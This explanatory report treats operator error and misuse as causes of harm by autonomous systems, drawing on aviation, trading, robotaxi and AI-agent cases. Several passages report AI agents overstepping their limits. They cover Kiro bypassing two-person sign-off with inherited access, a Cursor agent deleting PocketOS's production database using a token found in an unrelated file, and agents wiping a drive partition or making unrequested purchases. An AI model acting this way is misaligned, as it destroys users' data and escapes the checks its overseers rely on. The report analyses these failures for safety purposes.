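# Human operator error and misuse as causes of harm by autonomous systems

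## How people direct autonomous systems, and how they err

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once given a task, chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Aircraft autopilots, driver-assistance systems, trading programs, armed drones and software agents that write code or manage an inbox all fit that description to some degree. Such a system can do harm because a part fails, an attacker takes it over, or its software works towards something nobody wanted. It can also do harm while working much as its makers intended, because of what people told it to do, what they believed about it or what they used it for. These human causes are usually called operator error and misuse. Examples include a mistyped order on a trading desk, a driver trusting the car on a road it cannot handle, and owners using a machine for a job it was not built to do.

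Psychologists and engineers studied errors of this kind in cockpits, power stations and operating theatres long before people delegated tasks to chatbots, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### Operators and deployers

Autonomy comes in degrees. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 publicly reported incidents with AI agents and measured autonomy by how much work an agent does between points of human involvement. That interval depends partly on whoever configures the agent, who can set the same model to ask before each command or to run for an hour and report at the end.

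The operator is the person who gives the system its task, configures it, supervises it or answers its questions. Examples include a pilot programming an autopilot, a safety driver who sits in a test car ready to brake, a nurse who enters a dose into an infusion pump, and an office worker who types "sort out my inbox" to a software agent. Of these, only the office worker has not been trained for the role. Wang and colleagues emphasize that earlier research on supervising machines dealt with trained operators of equipment with fixed functions, whereas agents now take open-ended tasks, in everyday language, from anyone. Findings about pilots therefore probably apply only partly to office workers.

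The deployer is the organisation, such as an airline, hospital or employer, that puts the system into use and sets its permissions, limits and staffing. Operators work within those choices, often without knowing what they were. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was given a bug to fix and inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off that the company required for production changes. It deleted and recreated the environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for roughly 13 hours. Assigning the bug was the operator's decision, while letting the agent inherit an engineer's access was the deployer's. Someone who works alone and gives a coding agent her own passwords is both operator and deployer.

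### From intention to action and back

A user asked Claude Cowork, a desktop agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to clean up a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. Wang and colleagues classify this as a case of limited visibility, but the problem could have arisen at any of five steps between the command and the outcome.

1. Intention. The person wants something, here presumably a tidier desktop with everything precious still on it. Errors at this link lie in the plan. The person may want the system to do a job outside its intended purpose, which is the use for which the maker designed, tested and documented it, or may hold a false belief about what it can handle.
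2. Command. The person turns the intention into words, numbers or switch positions. Mistyped figures and wrong answers to the system's questions come in here, and so do mode errors: commands that would be right in one setting of the machine, given while it is in another.
3. Reading. The system turns the command into a goal and a series of steps. "Clean up" does not settle which files are clutter, and the system fills in whatever the instruction left open.
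4. Action. Permissions decide how far a bad reading can go. An agent that can move files but not delete them would have left the photographs somewhere on the disk.
5. Feedback. A display, a report or the consequence itself tells the person what happened, and the person corrects or stops the system. In this case the user could not see which files the agent was removing. Overreliance, which means trusting a system beyond its real performance, does its damage at this link too, since people who trust too much stop looking.

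Before operators use a system, the deployer decides whether it is ready. Validation means gathering evidence that the system safely does what its users need under real conditions. A deployer who skips validation leaves operators to discover the system's weaknesses.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought the main concern was feedback from the machine to its operator. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed out that having a switch to change the machine's course is not enough, because people may lack the information they need to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. When a machine processes data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

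A single chain is still a simplification, since the machine often observes the world too. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025), building on earlier work by LaMonica and colleagues, uses two loops instead. Person and machine each observe, orient, decide and act, possibly at very different rates, and each observes the other's output. The paper's worked example is an invented air traffic control tool that recommends a landing order. It was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when a controller under heavy workload missed a chance to bring an aircraft with a fuel emergency down sooner. If the controller repeatedly cannot make sense of the tool's recommendations in the time available, she may start to ignore the tool, or she may follow it without understanding it. The same fault in the feedback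 can therefore produce opposite human errors, and a designer who tries to prevent only one may well make the other more likely.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason developed the standard classification of unsafe acts. In *Human error* (2000), he calls those committed by people in direct contact with a system "active failures", and four kinds matter here.

- A slip is an action that differs from what the person meant to do: a trader means to sell 1,000 shares and types 10,000.
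- A lapse is a failure of memory: a prescriber forgets to cross a drug off a patient's chart, an example from *Understanding models of error and how they apply in clinical practice*.
- A mistake is an action carried out as meant, on a wrong plan or a wrong belief: a driver turns on lane-keeping in the belief that it will also brake for a lorry crossing the road.
- A violation is a knowing departure from a rule or instruction, usually without any wish to harm: the operators at Chernobyl broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another.

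Reason (1995) argued in *Understanding adverse events* that the labels matter because each kind needs its own remedy. He treats errors as problems in handling information and violations as problems of motivation, so a clearer display may help with errors but do nothing for violations. Slips and mistakes also need different remedies. A screen reading "Sell 10,000 shares?" gives a trader a fair chance of catching a slip, since she knows what number she had in mind. It gives almost no chance to a trader who holds a wrong belief, because she will read the question and agree with it. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason as saying that mistakes are much harder to detect, can go unnoticed for long periods, and remain open to argument even after somebody has spotted them.

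Reason further divides mistakes into rule-based ones, where a person misapplies a familiar rule or applies a bad one, and knowledge-based ones, where the situation is new and the person has to reason from an incomplete understanding of it. The errors people make in their first week with an agent are presumably knowledge-based, because few people have had time to build reliable rules of thumb for a tool that changes every few months.

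Active failures seldom cause harm alone. A latent condition is a weakness left by design, management or training that does no harm until an operator's error, or some other trigger, combines with it. Reason describes some latent conditions that make errors more likely, such as understaffing, fatigue and time pressure, and others that leave a lasting gap in the defences, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow. In a recent example, the company PocketOS had an access token that was issued for managing internet domains but also carried the authority to destroy live data, with no visible sign that it did. This caused no harm until a coding agent on a routine task used the token to delete the company's production database and its backups.

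Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Nobody can predict exactly which slip an operator will make, but an organisation can look for other holes in advance, such as an access token with too much authority. People have long disputed how much "human error" explains about why an accident happened.

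### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Whereas Reason's scheme classifies acts, *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) classifies the relation between people and automation, using four terms. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving operators with whatever tasks have not been automated.

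*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both too much trust and too little. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Disuse can be rational. Parasuraman and Riley attribute it mostly to false alarms, which they trace to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose one check in 1,000 meets a real fault, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of healthy cases. In 100,000 checks, the alarm sounds for 99 of the 100 faults and 999 of the 99,900 healthy cases, so only about 9% of the 1,098 alarms are genuine. An operator who starts to ignore this alarm has learned correctly from experience, but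 will one day ignore a real fault. The problem is the alarm's threshold, which was set before she began using it. This is why Parasuraman and Riley say that abuse by designers and managers promotes both misuse and disuse by operators.

Researchers still use the four terms. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) applies them to engineers who sign off AI output, and *The Compliance Gap* (2026) proposes a fifth, "AI-side misuse", for AI systems that rely too heavily on their tools. Larwood and colleagues shift the meaning slightly by asking whether a person intends to use the system's output as its designer meant. Misuse then includes using a machine for something it was not made for, as well as trusting it too far. The two belong together because in both cases a person relies on the system to do more than anyone has shown it can do.

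Neither operator error nor misuse, as this report uses the terms, involves malice. Much writing on AI risk uses "misuse" to mean using a system to hurt people, as a fraudster, a terrorist or a hostile state might. That is better called malicious use. From here on, "misuse" has its older, innocent sense, and the subject is harm that nobody intended.

An early classification of AI risks gave little room to innocent error and misuse by operators. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts the ways an AI system can become dangerous into eight cells, by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, through the system's self-modification). Malicious use falls under "on purpose", which Yampolskiy considered the most important problem. The operator appears in the cell for mistakes after deployment, in a sentence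 saying that a user might issue a "poorly thought-through command" that in hindsight would look obviously disastrous. The same cell holds software bugs, misheard speech and misaligned goals. Operator error fits poorly there, because Yampolskiy defines the "by mistake" column as side effects of poor design, and a person can give a foolish order to a well-designed machine. Overreliance and use outside the intended purpose have no cell of their own.

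Yampolskiy was mostly reasoning about systems that did not yet exist. Eleven years later, Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 records in two public incident repositories and kept 695 cases. In many of these, the agent misread an ordinary request, with no attacker or dangerous instruction involved. In the most frequent category, with 261 cases, the agent reached further or did more than the user thought she had delegated. The counts cover only publicly reported incidents, and the researchers decline to infer from them how often such incidents happen. But the cases show that the sentence in Yampolskiy's grid now describes a class of real accidents.

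### What autonomy changes about an ordinary error

People gave vague instructions and typed wrong numbers long before machines could act on them unattended, but autonomy lets more steps pass before anyone checks the work. A person who reviews every output can spot a poor draft and clarify a vague request, whereas an agent working alone builds each later step on its first misreading. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* summarises an earlier Anthropic study of its coding agent, Claude Code, which found that in the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

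Requiring operators to approve each action does not ensure that they pay attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, although they reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company also gave 1,053 paid testers coding sessions that included one plainly dangerous request, without warning them. They caught it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product, and testers in a practice environment had less to lose than people working on their own code. Neither fact easily explains why the rate fell during a session.

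In August 2026, Anthropic replaced user approval with an automated check as the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about such tools, accepts that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still lets 11% through.

The second change is speed. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Harm now happens faster. The deletion at PocketOS took roughly nine seconds. Speed also lets a system repeat an error before people can stop it. Wang and colleagues report that a fault-management bot at an Australian telecommunications firm sent out field technicians by mistake and kept sending them while staff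 were trying to stop it.

Finally, some actions cannot be undone. Reversing an action is possible only if whatever the reversal depends on still exists. Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Another agent, testing what it could do with a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list. When its user asked it to reverse the step, it reported that it could not restore the stranger's place.

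## Wrong commands, settings and answers

A machine can cause harm by doing exactly what its operator entered, if the entry was wrong. An engineer who tests the machine afterwards will find nothing broken. The harm can be as great as when a system does something its user never asked for, as with the agents that wiped a disk partition and gave up a stranger's place on a waiting list.

The operator may give a command meant for a different setting of the machine, enter the wrong number or the right number in the wrong unit, pick the wrong object, or give a wrong answer when the machine asks for help. All of these errors happen with knobs, number fields and yes-or-no buttons, where the machine has nothing to interpret. When instructions are in ordinary language, the machine must also work out what the words mean.

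### Mode errors and Air Inter Flight 148

The caps lock key is a mild example of a mode. The same keystrokes produce different letters depending on whether it is on. Someone typing a password sees only dots, so she discovers the mistake when the computer rejects the password. Mode errors are harder to notice than typing errors because the person pressed the keys she meant to press, but the machine was in a different state than she believed.

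On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in cloud and darkness. It descended far too steeply and hit a mountain 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

Pilots of the Airbus A320-111 used one knob to set the autopilot's descent. The number they dialled was the flight path angle in degrees in one mode and the vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute in the other. A push-button switched between the two modes. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111*, both numbers appeared in the same window, so a descent at 3.3 degrees was displayed as "-3.3" and a descent at 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". Apart from the decimal point, only a label near the digits showed which mode was selected.

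The captain had briefed an approach at 3.3 degrees, which at normal approach speed means descending at about 800 feet a minute, according to the inquiry. The autopilot instead descended at 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft had levelled off at 5,000 feet and struck ground at 2,620 feet, about 45 seconds after starting down. Losing that much height at the planned rate would have taken three minutes, so the error also took away most of the time the crew had to notice it. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain remarked that they needed to watch it.

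Nobody knows for certain why the autopilot had that setting. According to the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the investigators drew a tree of every possible cause, splitting each branch in two, and then cut the branches that the wreckage and the flight recorders ruled out. The engines and control surfaces had worked normally. The autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode, and had been since before the final turn. Three explanations survived:

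- The crew believed that the autopilot was in angle mode. They had either forgotten to switch it or pressed the wrong button when they tried. The Commission called this "quite probable".
- The captain knew that he was in vertical speed mode, but dialled the "33" he remembered from the briefing without thinking about what it stood for. The Commission called this "quite probable" too.
- The mode button failed, or the equipment passed a wrong value to the autopilot. The analysis calls this "not very probable".

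The Commission of Investigation rated two explanations of the crash in the same words. In the usual account, the pilots mistook one mode for the other. In the second explanation, the captain knew the mode but entered the wrong figure for it, which is not strictly a mode error. The Commission's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) states that the reason for the high rate of descent could not be established "with any degree of certainty". The Commission considered an equipment fault less likely, calling it "very improbable". The FAA's summary reports that the French investigators called the crew's error "highly probable", which is stronger than what they concluded.

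The best evidence for a human error is that the setting had the same two digits as the briefing. One full turn of the knob in vertical speed mode changed the setting by 3,200 feet a minute, so a hurried pilot could have turned it too far, meaning to refine the value later. But it would be quite a coincidence if a careless turn had stopped on those two digits, and the Commission considered this explanation possible but unlikely.

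The Commission's frequency estimates also suggest that mode errors are more common than faults that corrupt the selected value. Reported incidents suggested that mode errors the crew failed to notice for some time occurred about once in 100,000 flying hours. By the end of 1992, the A320 fleet had flown 1.4 million hours, and operators had identified one such fault. At those rates, there would be about 14 of these mode errors for each fault. The Commission warned that reporting systems always undercount. They probably miss a larger share of pilots' errors than of faults, because errors leave no broken part behind.

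Instructors had seen this confusion fairly often in training, and crews usually caught it quickly. This crew did not, for several reasons. They had changed their approach plan late, and radar guidance left them to one side of the approach track, so both pilots were busy with lateral navigation. Neither had much experience on the A320. The captain had flown it for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993). They barely spoke to each other and left out many of the prescribed call-outs. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system.

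The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) argued that crews' lapses in cross-checking could recur whatever their level of training, and that the design of the control inherently favoured mix-ups. A special certification condition had already required the A320 to show its active mode, and it did so in small characters that a pilot had to look at directly and then decode. The display was therefore useful mainly to pilots who already doubted which mode they were in, since those who felt sure had no reason to look.

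According to the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993), the French aviation authority had taken steps to warn airlines about confusing the two modes by 20 February 1992, a month after the crash, without waiting for proof. Two zeros were later added to the display, so the setting once shown as "-33" is now shown as "-3300".

### Right number, wrong field: the Citigroup trade

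If the captain did dial "33" from memory, he entered a correct figure, but the machine interpreted it in a different unit. A trader at Citigroup in London made much the same mistake on 2 May 2022, and in that case investigators could reconstruct nearly every step. Two British regulators examined the trade and fined the bank's London broker-dealer. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million.

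According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth US$58 million. The order system let traders set the size of a basket either by its value in dollars or by a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about US$7,700, so the system created orders to sell US$444 billion of shares, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

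The trader checked the size in a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. That morning the price feed was unavailable, and the software had substituted −1 for the missing price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total, but the trader did not look at them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft warnings, which the system let the trader dismiss with a single click, without reading them, and the trader did so. The soft warning most likely to reveal the error concerned the size of the whole basket, but it was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because the system lacked the market data to calculate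 one. Missing data had also undermined the trader's own check.

A final confirmation box, the kind of screen that ought to catch a slip, showed the remaining total more or less correctly, at about US$196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". By then the trader had already seen what looked like the right total and dismissed a long list of warnings, and perhaps took the last box for one more formality.

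The FCA's figures trace what became of the orders:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | US$444bn |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | US$248bn |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | US$7bn |
| Suspended while trading | 242 | US$163bn |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | US$24.6bn |

Most of the orders got past the hard blocks because the blocks applied to each stock separately, with a value limit of US$2 billion per order. Orders in the mistaken basket averaged about US$1.3 billion, compared with about US$166,000 in the basket the trader had intended, so an order could be thousands of times too large and still pass. A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped all of the orders. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the bank had never extended it to London.

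The orders went to an algorithm that splits large trades into small pieces and sells them over the day, so it had sold only US$1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled about 14 minutes later. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the bank lost US$48 million.

The bank's monitoring staff did not find the error. The usual team was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the warnings appeared. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and raised none of them. When the market dropped, its staff called other trading desks in the bank and read newswires to find out why. The trader discovered the mistake at 09:07 while looking at a separate risk screen, which should have shown the bank about US$1.1 billion ahead on one side of the market but showed it US$800 million ahead on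 the other, with the figure rising quickly. That screen displayed the effect of the command, while the check that had failed earlier appeared to do so but only repeated the trader's own number.

### Wrong objects

An operator can give a command of the right kind and amount but apply it to the wrong thing. A nurse might program the infusion pump of the patient in the next bed, or an administrator might restart the server listed just below the faulty one. In one variant of the Air Inter explanation, the pilot meant to change the autopilot's mode but pressed the button that changes the units of height. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down with weapons that worked as directed.

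Limits on size would have stopped the Citigroup trade, but they do little to stop a command applied to the wrong patient or server, because the dose is normal for some patients and restarting a server is routine. Operators need to check the target's identity, and they tend to do so by reading a name or number they already expect to see. A wrong target is also likely to go unnoticed for longer than a gross error in quantity, because the result looks normal until someone asks about the patient who should have had the drug.

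### Wrong answers to a machine's question

Many autonomous systems request human input when their confidence is low. This is often a safeguard, but it also lets the person who responds overrule a system that was behaving correctly.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, uses remote assistants who give the driving software information or advice to act on but do not steer the car. On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 in the morning, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that was loading children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant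 the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. One more car followed, and nobody was hurt.

Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the assistant gave that answer. The assistant may have misread the images or pressed the wrong key. The question was also flawed because it combined two questions. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the software could not distinguish between the two. Four drivers had also just acted as if they did not need to stop, which may have made the wrong answer seem more plausible if the assistant could see them.

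The January case is easily confused with a series of earlier ones. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings of school buses since the start of the school year when Waymo recalled its vehicles in December 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo blamed a software issue for incidents in which its cars slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on. The January case would have looked the same to a bystander, but a software update cannot correct an assistant's wrong answer unless the update changes how much weight the car gives to that answer.

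It is unclear how often this happens. The NTSB also mentions a passing on 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one on 25 March, but the Board's published account describes a wrong answer only in the 12 January case. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has since raised concerns about the use of remote assistants across the industry.

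In a smaller accident at Citigroup in May 2018, staff responded to a notice about one order without knowing it was half of a paired trade. A client was moving a shareholding from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its limit. According to the PRA, staff on another desk saw the notice for the purchase but not the one for the sale. The trader had not told them about the pair, and their screen did not link the two orders. They split the purchase into two parts and resubmitted it, which was a reasonable response to the notice they saw but wrong for the trade as a whole. The first part, for two million shares, went through at whatever price was available, with no sale to balance it. The share price jumped, then fell back the next morning, and the accident cost the bank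 US$2.7 million.

A general weakness of remote assistance is that the system determines what the assistant sees and how the question is worded, often when it has already misinterpreted something. A remote assistant who sees only a few camera images and a yes-or-no prompt may well be less reliable than the same person sitting in the car.

### Estimating the chance of an error

Designers want to know how likely such errors are before anyone makes them. An industry that keeps good records can count past errors, as the Air Inter inquiry tried to do. Most tasks have no such records, so analysts use methods known as human reliability assessment. One of the simplest is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the British human factors specialist Jerry Williams developed in the 1980s.

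The analyst first decides what type of task it is and takes the nominal error rate for that type, meaning the chance of error in ordinary conditions. She then picks from a list of adverse conditions, such as unfamiliarity or poor feedback. Each has a multiplier, which is the most it could increase the error rate. Finally she judges how strongly each condition applies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate is

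P = P₀ × [(M₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

where P₀ is the nominal rate, M the multiplier and A the assessed proportion. If a condition is absent, A is 0 and the bracket equals 1, which leaves the estimate unchanged. If it applies in full, the bracket equals the whole multiplier.

Suppose an operator has to change a machine's settings by following a procedure, a task with a nominal error rate of 0.003. She is short of time, which has a multiplier of 11, and the analyst puts the proportion at 0.4. She also has no obvious way to reverse a wrong action, which has a multiplier of 8 and which the analyst gives a proportion of 0.5.

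- Shortage of time: (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5
- No obvious way to reverse the action: (8 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 4.5
- Estimate: 0.003 × 5 × 4.5 = 0.0675

The operator will make this error about once in 15 attempts, instead of once in 333. The calculation also shows how much each remedy would help, which is perhaps more useful than the estimate itself. Adding an undo button would lower the estimate to 0.015, and removing the time pressure would lower it to 0.0135. These results are close, so a designer who could afford only one remedy might choose the cheaper. HEART's list also includes warnings that are too easy to override, which describes Citigroup's pop-up well.

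Critics object that almost every input is a judgement. The analyst chooses the task type, the conditions and the proportions, and small disagreements about these multiply. In the example, an analyst who halved both proportions would get 0.025, or one error in 40 attempts, while one who doubled them would get 0.216, or more than one in five. These results differ by a factor of almost nine, though neither analyst would be obviously wrong.

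Defenders of the method can point to tests against real data. In the best-known test, in the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 British practitioners to use HEART or one of two other techniques to estimate error rates for tasks whose true rates were known. Roughly seven in ten estimates came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is considerably better than guessing, and probably good enough to distinguish a task that goes wrong once in 10 attempts from one that goes wrong once in 10,000. But it is a poor basis for declaring a particular system safe, because a factor of ten either side of 0.0675 gives a range from under 1% to over 60%.

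Multiplication also causes problems when analysts combine the probability of an operator's error with the probability that a check will miss it. If an error has a probability of 0.0675 and a check misses one error in ten, the probability of an error getting through is 0.00675 only if the check is as reliable when the operator has made an error as at other times. At Citigroup, missing market data made the trader's own check misleading and left the basket warning without a figure, so an analyst who multiplied the two failure rates would have been far too optimistic.

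People who supervise autonomous systems are harder still to assess, because most of the time they have nothing to do. Researchers have begun to adapt the methods to them. Marilia Ramos and colleagues, for example, studied operators on shore who would oversee autonomous ships. They broke down avoiding a collision into what an operator must notice, decide and do, and worked out how each step could fail. Designers can use such an analysis to find where errors can occur, but not to get reliable error rates for jobs that few people have done yet.

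Companies may do better to measure error rates directly where they can. In Anthropic's test of people approving a coding agent's actions, the participants missed about 86% of the dangerous commands. An analyst starting from a nominal rate of 0.003 would have to assume adverse conditions that multiplied it almost 290 times to reach that figure. Approving an agent's commands is a different task from changing a setting by procedure, so this result does not refute HEART, but it suggests that rates borrowed from older jobs could be badly wrong for new ones. Robotaxi companies could measure their assistants' error rate by having a second person review a sample of their answers. Analysts cannot calculate that rate from a single wrong answer in Austin until someone also publishes how many questions the assistants answered.

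## Vague instructions and excessive permissions for AI agents

A journalist asked Operator, a web-browsing agent made by OpenAI, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. Operator bought a dozen through a delivery service and charged about $31 to his card, according to Wang and colleagues, whose collection of 695 agent incidents includes the case. The journalist had not said that he wanted to see the options before Operator bought anything, but his request contained no mistaken entry like the 58 million typed into Citigroup's field for units.

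When an operator types a number into a field, investigators can compare it with the number she intended. A request in ordinary language is harder to check because it relies on the listener to supply conditions that the speaker never thinks to mention. People usually do this without noticing. An employee asked to fix a login problem, for example, does not need to be told to leave the customer records in place. An operator can therefore give an agent an instruction that says what she means, and would be good enough for a colleague, but still leaves the agent room to do serious damage.

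### From an incomplete request to a harmful action

Longer instructions help only with the conditions an operator can foresee. An operator who asks an agent to fix a login can forbid deletions, purchases and emails to customers, but she cannot list everything the agent should avoid, and the action that causes harm may well be one that nobody thought of.

An agent fills gaps in its instructions by guessing. Some guessing is necessary, since nobody would use an agent that stopped at every ambiguity, and most of the guesses are probably fine. But a long task requires many of them. Suppose an agent makes 50 choices that its instructions do not settle, and each has a 99% chance of matching what the user would have wanted. If the choices are independent, the chance that all 50 match is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so about two sessions in five would contain at least one wrong guess. Real guesses are not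 independent, because a false assumption early in a task affects the later choices that depend on it. With the same average accuracy, fewer sessions would contain a wrong guess, but those that did would tend to contain several.

Most wrong guesses do little harm, but the potential harm depends on the agent's credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that let it act on somebody's behalf. Many agents run with all of their user's access, which is usually far more than any single task needs. An agent may also find credentials nobody meant to give it, for example in a file on the same computer. It may therefore be able to do much more than anyone decided to allow.

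Finally, an agent's action takes effect before anyone sees it, because computer services generally execute a valid command at once, whether a person or a program sent it. Approval prompts let a person check the agent's guess before it acts, but they help only if the person reads them, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command.

### Do agents ask or guess?

An agent could avoid many of these accidents by asking a question. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether coding agents do so. They used a language model to rewrite the problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real software problems, as summaries that left out details. Agents then worked with the full description, with only the summary, or with the summary and a simulated user who knew the full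 description and could answer questions.

Agents that asked questions used the answers well enough to solve more problems than agents that had only the summary. But the models were poor at telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, and they tended to go ahead without asking unless the researchers' instructions encouraged them to interact.

The experiment used models from 2024, and newer agents may ask for clarification more readily. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that on the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask more often than its users interrupted it, but this doesn't show that it asked at the right moments. The experiment measured failed repairs, which have minor consequences, so it doesn't show how often agents guess before doing something irreversible.

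Asking questions also probably can't prevent every such accident, because an agent that treats a false assumption as settled has no reason to ask about it. The A320's mode label had a similar weakness: it mainly helped pilots who already had doubts.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a widely used tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

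Reports differ on whether anyone had asked the agent to clean something up. Jer Crane, the company's founder, gives the most detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* and mentions no such instruction. Railway, the cloud company that stored the data, had good reason to mention one, but Railway also said in its statement that nobody told the agent to delete a database.

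According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the service where developers test changes before customers see them. When it found credentials that did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage much like a disk. This required a token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task.

Crane had created the token so that PocketOS could add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any command, including deletion. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system deleted the live data in about nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

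Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but it gave no such period to programs that sent the same command directly to its servers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's statement on the incident, that automated scripts had long relied on the direct route, and that the company had built most of its protections into the parts of the service that people click through. People who write scripts usually decide in advance what the scripts will delete, whereas the agent used the same route but chose what to delete as it worked.

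When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. That would explain the facts, but it is weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action produces new text in response to the question, and Crane asked after a disaster.

The agent also listed the safety rules it had broken, which Crane treats as a confession. But the rule it quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Any sensible engineer would have understood that the rule's purpose also covered the volume, although its wording listed only the dangers its writers had in mind.

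Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them. The most recent other backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

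The data was later recovered. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Mason Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), written for ABC News, reports that both companies confirmed the recovery. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. However, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether recovery was possible, and he announced the recovery on the Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

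Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that they could not. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that the token involved had the widest access available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious and led users towards granting too much access.

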